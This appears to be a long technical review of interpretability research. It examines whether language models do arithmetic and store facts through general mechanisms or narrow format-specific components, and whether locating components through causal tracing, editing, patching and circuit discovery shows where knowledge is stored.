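The main disagreement is about whether the model first computes a common intermediate result. If layers 14 to 18 produce one representation of 66 and later neurons respond to its properties, the rules are the last stage of a single calculation, whereas if each neuron combines 44 and 22 in its own way, there is no such calculation. The ablations of rule neurons do not settle this, because switching off neurons for results ending in 6 would damage sums ending in 6 in either case. Damaging the representation of the sum before the rule neurons use it would be more informative. All the rules about the result should then fail together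 if they share that representation, but not if they work independently.

### What would count as an algorithm

A method can be an algorithm without resembling column addition. If a model always gets the last digit right and its estimate of the sum is always off by less than 5, choosing the number nearest the estimate with that last digit always gives the exact answer. Claude's two paths would meet this standard if the lookup table covered every pair of digits and the estimate were always that close. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is 10 too low.

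The test is whether the steps guarantee the right answer for every pair of numbers in some range, including pairs not seen in training. A collection of rules can pass if together the rules cover every pair. Llama-3-8B's errors show that its arithmetic doesn't guarantee right answers, but a sound method carried out with imprecise activations would also produce errors.

These experiments also used only numbers up to 300, each of which fit in one token, while column addition works for numbers of any length. Gemma-2-9B gives every digit its own token, so it needs extra steps to combine the digits into a number before it can place that number on a helix. The findings may not apply to such models.

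Language models may also do arithmetic in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the same training data, small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm, and some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. If this happens in networks that only add, a large language model could easily combine several methods.

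### Ordering weights by loss curvature

If arithmetic depends on narrow rules, it should rely on weights that most other text rarely uses. The weight edit by Merullo and colleagues bears on this prediction. They ranked parts of the weights by loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when the weights move in a particular direction. They estimated it for OLMo-2-7B as follows:

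1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a going in and the gradients g at its output, which measure how sensitive the error is to that output.
2. They averaged these into two tables, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ], and found the main directions of each: vⱼ with strength μⱼ for A, and uᵢ with strength λᵢ for G.
3. They rewrote the matrix as a sum of components, W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, and gave each component a curvature score of λᵢμⱼ. The score is high when text often activates the component's input direction and the error is sensitive to its output direction.
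4. They kept the highest-scoring components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this for two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

Averaging over a large sample of text separates widely used components from narrow ones. If changing one component raises the error by 1 on each of 1,000 passages, and changing another raises it by 100 on only one of them, the average effects are 1 and 0.1. The second component ranks lower even though it is vital for that one passage. Components that help a model recite particular texts should rank low for the same reason.

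The edited model kept very different shares of its original performance on different tasks:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic thus falls between factual recall and recitation. The loss was quite specific. On a difficult multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science. Accuracy also fell more on facts that rarely appear in text than on common ones. It fell by 78% on companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

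The school problem that the edited model got wrong, from a collection called GSM8K, asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The model still planned the solution and correctly multiplied 4 by 20 and 2 by 80, as it had before the edit. Its only error was in the final addition, where it gave 220 instead of 260.

This pattern fits either a collection of narrow rules or a precise general method that the model uses only for arithmetic. In the example above, the component that matters to one passage in 1,000 could hold a memorised sentence or part of a complete adding circuit. Curvature measures how widely the model uses a component across text, not how general the component's contents are. Merullo and colleagues similarly note that low-curvature directions could contain precise structure such as the helix.

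### Comparing quantities

A comparison such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" can test rules of thumb against an exact method. The exact method converts both lengths to the same unit. A rule of thumb weighs two cues separately: 110 is a larger number than 1.2, but a metre is a larger unit than a centimetre.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, measured how close each comparison was with

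margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r is the number, s is the size of the unit and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2. The margin is therefore about −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger.

Seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters compared lengths and masses. Their accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. This alone does not favour the rules-of-thumb explanation, because a model that converted units imprecisely would also struggle with close comparisons.

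The researchers therefore tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one quantity over the other. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the margin between the quantities explained 69% of the variation across all comparisons but only 2% among close ones. Two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 82% across all comparisons and 76% among close ones. The sizes of the two quantities on a common scale explained only 3.5% among close comparisons. In close comparisons, the model's choices thus followed which number and which unit were larger more than the exact difference between the quantities.

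Sasaki and colleagues then looked for parts of the model's activations that correspond to these differences and swapped them between prompts. Swapping the parts for the number difference and the unit difference changed the answer as predicted more often than swapping the parts for the two converted quantities. But swapping the parts for the converted quantities also worked better than chance, so the model may represent those quantities to some extent. The researchers caution that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism, and that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

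### Changes of wording and written reasoning

If arithmetic is a collection of narrow rules, a wording might cause errors by activating only some of the relevant neurons, or all of them too weakly, rather than by switching addition off. The errors should then often share properties with the right answer. For "forty-four plus twenty-two", 76 would have the right last digit and 63 would be about the right size. This prediction also depends on whether the same rules handle several forms of a problem, as Naganna and colleagues report for symbols, word problems and code.

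Nearly all the evidence about these mechanisms comes from answers computed in a single pass, so it does not measure what current models can do with written reasoning. Written steps still contain small calculations that the model has to do internally, and one of those went wrong in the sheep problem. Sasaki and colleagues also examined sample outputs from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model often converted the units explicitly and correctly, sometimes in both directions. When the two quantities were far apart, it sometimes just noted that one was clearly larger.

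## The view that facts are stored separately for each question format

A stored fact could serve only some kinds of question, much as a narrow rule for addition covers only some numbers. Elhelo and colleagues argue that language models store many facts this way, so a model needs different components to name the capital of France than to pick Paris from a list.

A database with one entry per fact gives the same answer however the question is asked. To test whether language models have this property, which they call task-invariance, Elhelo and colleagues used six question formats:

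- completing a sentence, such as "The capital city of France is"
- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
- choosing the right answer from four options
- choosing the wrong answer from two options
- judging whether a statement is true

Sentence-completion, fill-in-the-blank and open questions require the model to produce an answer, while multiple-choice and true/false questions only require it to recognise one. The facts covered countries' capitals and official languages, the countries of landmarks, the cities of company headquarters and the instruments musicians play.

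### When facts appear during training

If a fact is stored in one entry that is used for every question format, a model that learns the fact should be able to use it in every format it can already handle. Elhelo and colleagues tested this on two open models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, using versions saved during training. For the smaller model, they used 105 saved versions and 230 facts, with ten wordings of each question per format.

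They counted a fact as acquired in a format when the probability of the right answer, averaged over the wordings and adjusted for guessing, first exceeded 0.6. The adjustment sets guessing to 0 and certainty to 1, so a four-option question needs an actual probability above 0.70 and a true/false question needs one above 0.80. A format counted as acquired once the model had acquired at least a quarter of the facts in it. A single store then predicts that

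E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, t̄), E(·, t) )

Here E(f, t) is the training step at which the model acquires fact f in format t, E(f, t̄) is the earliest step at which it acquires f in any other format, and E(·, t) is the step at which it acquires format t. Once the model has acquired both the fact in some other format and format t itself, it should be able to produce the fact in format t. For example, OLMo-3-7B acquired open questions at about step 85,000 and four-option questions at about step 99,000. If it could name France's capital by step 90,000, it should have been able to pick Paris from four options by about step 99,000.

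Of the 1,380 combinations of fact and format, 349 could not be used to test the prediction, often because the model had acquired the fact in that format first. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the remaining 1,031, and for 50.3% with the larger 32B model. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, it failed for 49.2% with the smaller model but only 33.5% with the larger one, although this threshold left about a third fewer combinations to test.

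Some of these failures are compatible with a single store. A weak association between France and Paris may be enough to pick Paris from four options but not to produce it unaided. The results partly fit this explanation. When the model had acquired a fact in a multiple-choice format, it acquired the fact on time in other formats (excluding true/false) in only 3–42% of cases, compared with 40–90% when it had acquired the fact by producing the answer. But the model could still produce many facts in one format and not use them in another. The deadline may be too strict for some of these, since a format that works for a quarter of the facts may not yet be reliable for the rest.

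A second test modelled the log-probability of the right answer as a sum:

log p = μ + α_f + β_t + γ_ft + ε

The term α_f measures how well the model knows the fact, β_t how easy the format is, and ε the variation between wordings. The interaction γ_ft measures how much better or worse the model does on a particular fact in a particular format than α_f and β_t predict. Elhelo and colleagues argue that the interaction should be zero if all formats share one store, and they rejected that hypothesis at every stage of training. In the final 7B model, the interaction explained 23% of the variance, compared with 35% for the fact, 3% for the format and 39% for wording.

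However, a zero interaction is a demanding standard. If one capital is three times as probable as another in an open question, it must also be three times as probable in a multiple-choice question. Listing the options could make both capitals easy to identify and close the gap, even if the model uses the same entries for both formats.

### Different components for different formats

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the components behind each combination of fact and format. They adapted a method from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023), which used it on GPT-2 to find small sets of weights that the model needs for a group of related facts.

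The researchers trained masks that each select a small set of attention heads and neurons that is necessary, sufficient and specific for one fact in one format. For each fact, they trained one mask per format, in random order, and did not let a mask use components that an earlier one had selected.

For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected components cut accuracy by 29–89% in the targeted format, but changed it by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format. Restoring the components' activations recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost when a placeholder replaced the subject. Gemma-2-27B showed a similar pattern on two sets of facts, with drops of 10–93% in the targeted format and changes of at most 2% elsewhere. For official languages in that model, the components found for filling in a blank also recovered 45% of the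 lost accuracy on open questions, which was the one clear sign of sharing between formats.

Even without the ban on overlap, most of the neurons selected for the same fact in two formats differed, so the ban does not explain the separation. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.05, which is more than chance would produce (0.004 for random sets from the same layers).

These experiments included only facts that the model recalled reliably in every format. They are evidence that consistent answers can come from different components, but they do not explain why a model answers correctly in one format and fails in another. The training experiment covered such failures, but it used different models and did not locate any components.

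### Overlap between formats

To measure how cleanly a mask isolates its target, Elhelo and colleagues calculated an entanglement score:

entanglement = ⅓ [ (1 − drop on the target) + change in other facts + change in other formats ]

A score of 0 means the mask destroyed the targeted answer and affected nothing else. Averaged over three models and five sets of facts, the score was 0.25 for true/false questions, 0.24 for choosing the wrong answer, 0.15 for choosing the right one, 0.13 for filling in a blank and 0.12 for open questions. It was 0.09 for two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given landmark.

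The components for recognising an answer are thus harder to isolate, but a high score does not always mean that formats share them. Suppose a mask cuts accuracy on its target by 80% and changes accuracy on other facts and in other formats by 5% each. Its score is (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.10. If the drop on the target were only 40%, the score would rise to 0.23 with no extra change elsewhere. The drop might be small because the mask had to leave shared components intact, or because the model had other ways to reach the answer.

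### Written reasoning

If a model stores a fact separately for several formats, written reasoning might let it use a copy that belongs to another format. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by switching off the same components while the model either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first. The results for the countries of landmarks in Gemma-2-9B were typical:

| Components switched off | Accuracy lost when answering directly | Accuracy lost with written reasoning |
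|---|---|---|
| Those for the question's own format | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for the most damaging other format | At most 8% | 11–31% |

When the model lacked the components for a question's own format, writing out its reasoning recovered much of the lost performance. However, written reasoning also made the model depend more on the components for other formats. The researchers conclude that reasoning draws on several format-specific stores.

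The model plausibly restates the fact in another format. If it writes "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt" before choosing an option, it turns the multiple-choice question into a sentence to complete and can then read the answer from its own text. This would work whether the formats have separate copies of the fact or separate routes to one copy. The losses from switching off other formats' components are also harder to interpret, because a model has more chances to make a mistake when it writes up to 200 tokens than when it answers directly.

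### Separate copies or separate routes

The simplest alternative to separate copies is one store of facts with a different readout mechanism for each format. Elhelo and colleagues argue that their controls rule this out. With a shared store, switching off the readout for multiple-choice questions should damage every fact in that format, and switching off a stored fact should damage it in every format. Neither happened, so whatever the masks isolated depends on both the fact and the format. The researchers add that any readout this specific already encodes which fact it serves, so calling it storage or retrieval makes no difference to their conclusion.

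But neurons specific to one fact and one format may identify which fact to retrieve without storing it, just as a library can have several index cards for one book. For example, some neurons might respond to France only in multiple-choice questions and activate a stored entry that other formats also use. Changing that entry would then change the answer in every format.

The sufficiency test does not distinguish between these possibilities. The placeholder removes "France" from the prompt, so activations that merely identify France could be enough to restore "Paris".

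The search could also find a group of components that looks specific to one format even though none of its members is. For example, neuron A might add 1 to the right answer's score in both open and multiple-choice questions, while neuron B adds 1 in open questions but subtracts 1 in multiple-choice questions. Switching off both lowers the score by 2 in open questions and leaves it unchanged in multiple-choice questions, so the pair looks specific to open questions although both formats use both neurons.

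In response to the general worry about search artefacts, Elhelo and colleagues note that they measured the effects on wordings and facts the search had not used, which is good evidence that the masks work beyond their training examples. However, the search had already penalised damage to the same fact in each of the other formats. A stricter test would leave one format out of the search, then check whether the mask leaves answers in that format intact.

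### Redundancy within a format

Separate masks for two formats are weaker evidence of separate storage if a search can also find separate masks for one format. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by penalising connections that an earlier search had selected. When the task was to choose between two names, such as John and Mary, they found two sets of connections that each gave the right name every time. Each set contained less than 4% of the model's connections, and their Jaccard overlap was 0.04.

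Across nine tasks, the overlap between the connections in such pairs was between 0.04 and 0.11. The components they joined overlapped much more, between 0.49 and 0.93, so the circuits differed mainly in how information flowed between components. These figures are not directly comparable with Elhelo's, because Elhelo's masks select components rather than connections. Still, a task can have nearly separate circuits even when its format never changes.

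Models can also store facts redundantly. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) introduced the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for different sets of neurons that store the same fact, so that the model needs only one of them. The term comes from biology, where different structures can perform the same function. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), Chen, Cao and colleagues looked for such sets in GPT-2. Suppressing some of a fact's sets lowered the probability of the answer by 9% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 56%.

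Removing one of several interchangeable sets should do little harm, because the others can still supply the fact, whereas removing the only copy that serves a format should make the model fail in that format. Elhelo and colleagues measured drops of 29–89%, which look more like the loss of an only copy. But their search favors masks that cause large drops, so a mask could include several interchangeable sets at once.

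*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of selected groups of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one example, the answer to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* is "Scar", but copying the group's activations from a simpler question about the film's main character made the model answer "Simba". Copying the full group's activations reversed the model's preference in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone.

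Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating the search for the same fact and format while excluding the components already found. If a second mask worked as well as the first, the lack of overlap between formats would be weak evidence of how the model organises its facts.

### Separation by wording

Different wordings in the same format can also appear to use different neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used three methods to find the neurons behind fill-in-the-blank questions, then compared the results for several wordings of each fact. For 77% of facts in Llama-3-8B, all three methods found too little overlap between wordings for the neurons to be classed as consistent. A different threshold for overlap gave 70%.

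Elhelo's masks nevertheless worked on wordings that the search had not used. The two results are compatible, because scoring neurons for one wording at a time can pick up what is specific to that wording, whereas training a mask on five wordings has to isolate what they share. Training a mask on several question formats together might likewise reveal a store that they share. The search by Elhelo and colleagues could not easily find one, because it penalised damage to the same fact in other formats.

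*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that several forms can share one stored fact. Jang, Kim and Lee trained a 410-million-parameter model on invented facts, written only as statements such as "The capital of X is Y." Afterwards, the model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:", which is formatted like a list entry.

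They then ran the list form again, but replaced the model's internal vector just before the answer with the vector from the statement form. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Vectors from statements about other capitals (95.1%) or about currencies (94.6%) worked almost as well, so the inserted vector was not supplying the answer. The model also could not have learned a separate copy of these facts for the list form, because it had never seen them in that form.

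This result shows that a model can store a fact and fail to retrieve it. It does not settle whether facts are stored separately for the formats that Elhelo and colleagues studied, because a statement and a list entry both require the model to produce the capital, while a multiple-choice question requires it to select an option. The model was also small and learned the facts through brief extra training. A larger model may have seen common facts in many formats during its original training, which would have given it more opportunity to learn separate copies.

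### Facts across languages

A model trained on several languages could store each fact once, or once per language. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) found evidence of both in mBERT, an early multilingual model trained on Wikipedia. The model used different neurons across languages for some facts and the same neurons for others. It also gave some facts correctly in languages whose training text did not contain them, which suggests that it had transferred them from another language.

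Other research finds a shared stage of recall followed by a language-specific one. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), a function vector formed in one language also worked with an input in another. The paper concludes that representations of the subject and relation are largely independent of language, but that extracting the answer is language-specific. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) also describes a shared stage of recall before the model selects an answer in the target language.

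Recall can fail at either stage. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that a model sometimes fails to form the right intermediate answer, which is typically in English, and sometimes forms it but then gives a wrong answer in the target language. The second kind of error cannot be due to a missing fact, because the model has already retrieved it.

Differences in accuracy between languages are therefore weak evidence of separate storage. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) found that models could recall facts about a country in that country's language but struggled in other languages, and attributed this to language-specific memorisation. The same pattern could appear if a model stored an answer in a form shared across languages but failed to convert it into the target language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found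 that how often a fact appeared in the training text explained most of the model's success in recalling it, although some rare facts seemed to benefit from transfer between languages.

Question formats, like languages, might share a representation of the subject and relation before using different mechanisms to produce the answer. But a mechanism that extracts every fact in one language corresponds to one that extracts every fact in one format, and damaging the latter would have affected far more facts than Elhelo's masks did. The research on languages makes a shared stage more plausible, but it doesn't explain why some components seem to matter for only one fact in one format.

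### From facts to procedures

If a model has no copy of a fact for true/false questions, strengthening its signal for that format will not help, because there is no copy to retrieve. The model would have to learn the fact again in that format or use written reasoning to reach another copy. Trying to edit or remove the fact through open questions could also leave it available in other formats.

Elhelo and colleagues tested only facts that link a subject to an object, so their results do not show whether models also duplicate procedures. Storing a second way to add would probably take more capacity than storing a country's capital twice, because the second way to add must work for many pairs of numbers, while a second copy of a fact needs only one more association.

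## Whether locating a component shows that something is stored there

The four views rest largely on experiments that locate components, and researchers often build a longer argument on such a result. For the Space Needle, it runs as follows:

1. Restoring a middle-layer activation at the end of "Space Needle" brings back the answer "Seattle".
2. So the activation carries the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle.
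3. So the weights of that layer store the fact.
4. So editing those weights is the way to change it.

Only the first line is an observation. The others are inferences, and each can fail even if the ones before it hold.

### Tracing results and successful edits

If the whole argument held, an edit should work best in the layer where causal tracing finds the fact. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completed correctly. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, tried nine layers separately, and scored each edit as

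rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of the new answer, and 0 means that the edit changed nothing. For the same fact and layer, they also measured what share of the lost probability tracing restored.

ROME's average score was 99% in layer 6, the layer researchers usually edit in this model, and above 96% in every other layer except the last. Yet tracing placed many facts well away from layer 6, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. In layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing located there. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

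Because ROME almost always succeeded, there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. The other editing problems that Hase and colleagues tried are therefore a fairer test. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the original problem was to make the model answer "Sweden". They added four more:

- Tracing reversal makes the model give whatever answer it gives when noise hides the subject.
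- Fact erasure makes "Spain" less likely.
- Fact amplification makes "Spain" more likely than it already is.
- Fact forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject, which closely imitates causal tracing.

They tested these problems with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

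Hase and colleagues conclude that how well an edit works is essentially unrelated to where tracing locates the fact. They tested only short English prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they caution that the result may differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

### Where information passes and where an edit can override it

Tracing can still be correct despite this result. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the output.

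Editing one layer can change a model's answer even if other layers store the fact, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If layers 16 to 20 together added 5 to the score of "Seattle", for example, and an edit to layer 6 added 9 to the score of "Paris", the model would answer "Paris" even though the weights that favour "Seattle" had not changed. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

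Their reply defends tracing but weakens another kind of evidence. Many studies check that they have located something by editing or suppressing it there and watching the behaviour change. If how to edit a fact is a separate question from where it is stored, a successful edit adds little to the evidence that the fact was there. Tracing still helped in the design of ROME by pointing to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens.

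### An effect through an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a more specific account of how an edit can succeed in a layer that does not hold the fact, starting from a problem with patching part of an activation.

An activation carries many kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in it, meaning one weighted combination of its values. They often find this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction until patching it changes the model's answer as intended.

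The simplest example is a network that has three hidden units and outputs whatever number it receives. Unit A copies the input, but the output doesn't depend on A. Unit B is always 0, though the network would add twice B's value to the output if B were anything else. Unit C copies the input and passes it to the output.

| Run | A | B | C | Output (2B + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
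| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with A + B patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch sets the sum A + B to 5 and leaves the difference A − B at 1. This makes B equal 2, a value it never takes in a normal run, and the output becomes 5. The information came from A and the influence on the output came from B, and the network itself never connects the two. Judged by the output alone, though, the direction A + B seems to carry the input through the network.

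Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the sentences in which the model has to choose between John and Mary. They trained a direction among the neurons of layer 8 to switch the model's record of which name came first. Patching this direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%, but patching all of the layer's neurons increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, which plays the role of A, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. By contrast, patching a direction trained in the residual stream had a similar effect to patching the whole stream. The two reduced the lead by 140.7% and 123.6%, enough to reverse it.

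The same problem appeared in factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching a trained direction could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole layer barely changed the scores for Paris and Rome. Makelov and colleagues also showed that, across many middle layers, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction. ROME could therefore succeed by opening a pathway through a layer that normally contributes nothing to the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in almost any layer.

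### Illusion or geometry

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these effects as facts about the geometry of a network's activations that a good method should discover.

Their main objection is that the test that exposed A + B as an illusion would also count C, the correct explanation, as one. Everyone agrees that C carries the input to the output in the toy network. But the output depends on 2B + C, so it also ignores part of the direction C. After removing that part, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the toy network are arbitrary, because rotating its hidden space swaps the roles of the directions, but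 they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The direction in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three components that each removed nearly half of the lead would together change it. The objection to the factual experiment is harder to answer. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and was not tested on others, so it may only produce one particular answer.

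The objection about the toy network does not affect the other comparison, in which one direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined this comparison on a much larger scale. They proved that when an activation is split into parts at right angles, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has the opposite effect. For example, if one part moves the answer by 5 and the rest moves it by −4, the whole moves it by about 1.

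In six small models, patching a direction trained with DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review. Patching the whole activation at a verb's position in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire review did, while patching only the trained direction moved it 86% as far. Much of the extra effect came from attention, because a trained direction can make later heads attend more to the patched position than they normally would.

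The excess comes largely from the training objective, which in DAS usually rewards a larger effect without limit. Just before the output, DAS directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of replacing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the results were within about 3% of it. A large effect from a trained direction is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that direction, and researchers should compare it with the effect of patching the whole activation, which involves no training.

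Elhelo and colleagues aimed their masks at a target probability instead of the largest possible effect, so this bias should affect the masks less. But a mask can still separate components whose effects normally cancel out.

### Finding grammar with the same methods

Even when an activation carries a fact, the weights around it may not store that fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the inference that they do in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, by applying fact-locating methods to grammar.

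Niu and colleagues began with the method from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. It raises a neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value, adds up how strongly the answer's probability responds, and keeps the two to five neurons that matter most across many prompts. They used it on BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, with sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that horses" would be ungrammatical. The search found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared in the results for every plural determiner-noun pair and no singular pair. Grammatical number was about as easy to localise as facts, and its neurons lay in the same upper layers.

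Niu and colleagues infer that the plural neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and only resembles a rule of grammar. Suppressing it also made words the search had not used, such as "both" and "several", less likely, which is consistent with a neuron for plurality. However, "scattered" became less likely too. That word occurs more often with plural nouns, as in "scattered showers", but does not require them, since English also allows "scattered rioting".

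Suppressing the neurons switched at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. For facts, an earlier evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite found that the same method produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME changed answers far more reliably, but its effects were narrow. After it edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge, and that an explanation of recall must include attention and the rest of the circuit.

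If the search finds a few neurons for "those" as readily as for "Ottawa", then finding a few neurons is not special evidence of a stored fact. The comparison with grammar doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere, since one memory could hold both facts and grammatical patterns. Suppressing the neurons might also have a small effect because there are backup copies. The failed reversal is what we would expect from an addressable memory, since reversing a fact changes its address. Whether to call such a memory "knowledge" is partly a question of definition.

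### Searching the weights directly

All of these methods depend on particular prompts. In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) searched the weights without running the model. They took the model's vector for the token "CEO" and looked for the feed-forward neurons whose keys were closest to it in direction.

In OPT-6.7B, switching off the closest 2% of these units cut accuracy at naming companies' chief executives to 7%, while switching off the same number of random units left it at 87%. Accuracy on national capitals stayed at 100%, so the damage was quite specific. The method also worked on Bloom, a 176-billion-parameter model far larger than those in most of this research.

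These neurons are clearly important for questions about chief executives, but they may not store any names. The search selected them because their keys match the word "CEO", so they might only detect the relation and pass it on. Losing them would then disrupt the answers to every question about chief executives, even if all the names remained intact elsewhere.

### One circuit for two tasks

A faithful circuit may not correspond to one mechanism, even though it accounts for most of the model's performance and so might seem like safer evidence than a few neurons. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two tasks, addition (such as "10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the model has to remember what goes with what. For example, a prompt lists which box holds a key and which holds a rose, and the model then has to name the contents of one of them.

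They searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times, using additions only, binding only, and equal numbers of both. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the connections between components. Its faithfulness depended on the examples used to find it:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
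| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The model is unlikely to add numbers and track boxes with one shared mechanism, because the first two rows show that neither separate circuit can do the other's task. A researcher who saw only the last row could easily conclude the opposite. The connections in the mixed circuit also suggest separate mechanisms, since it shares 15% of them with the addition circuit only, 55% with the binding circuit only, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

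The usual search hides such mixtures because it averages each connection's importance over all the examples. Rai and colleagues therefore first grouped the examples by which connections mattered for each one, then looked for a circuit in each group. On mixtures of different tasks, this method put the tasks into separate groups without using task labels. The same problem can arise within what looks like a single task, since circuits for some of its variants fail on others.

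### Circuits that unrelated tasks share

A circuit can also be necessary for a task because it is necessary for almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks including addition, Boolean logic, choosing between two names, and school science questions. For each example, they kept the 10% of components that mattered most. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of its examples.

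They built the circuits twice, once from attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and once from individual neurons. The results were almost opposite:

| | Heads and whole layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from switching off a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

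The circuits of heads and layers were consistent from one example to the next, but they were not specific to their tasks. Switching off one task's circuit harmed a different task about as much as switching off that different task's own circuit. The circuits for two tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 of the model's 28 feed-forward layers. Addition was a partial exception. Switching off the components in its circuit that were not in another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

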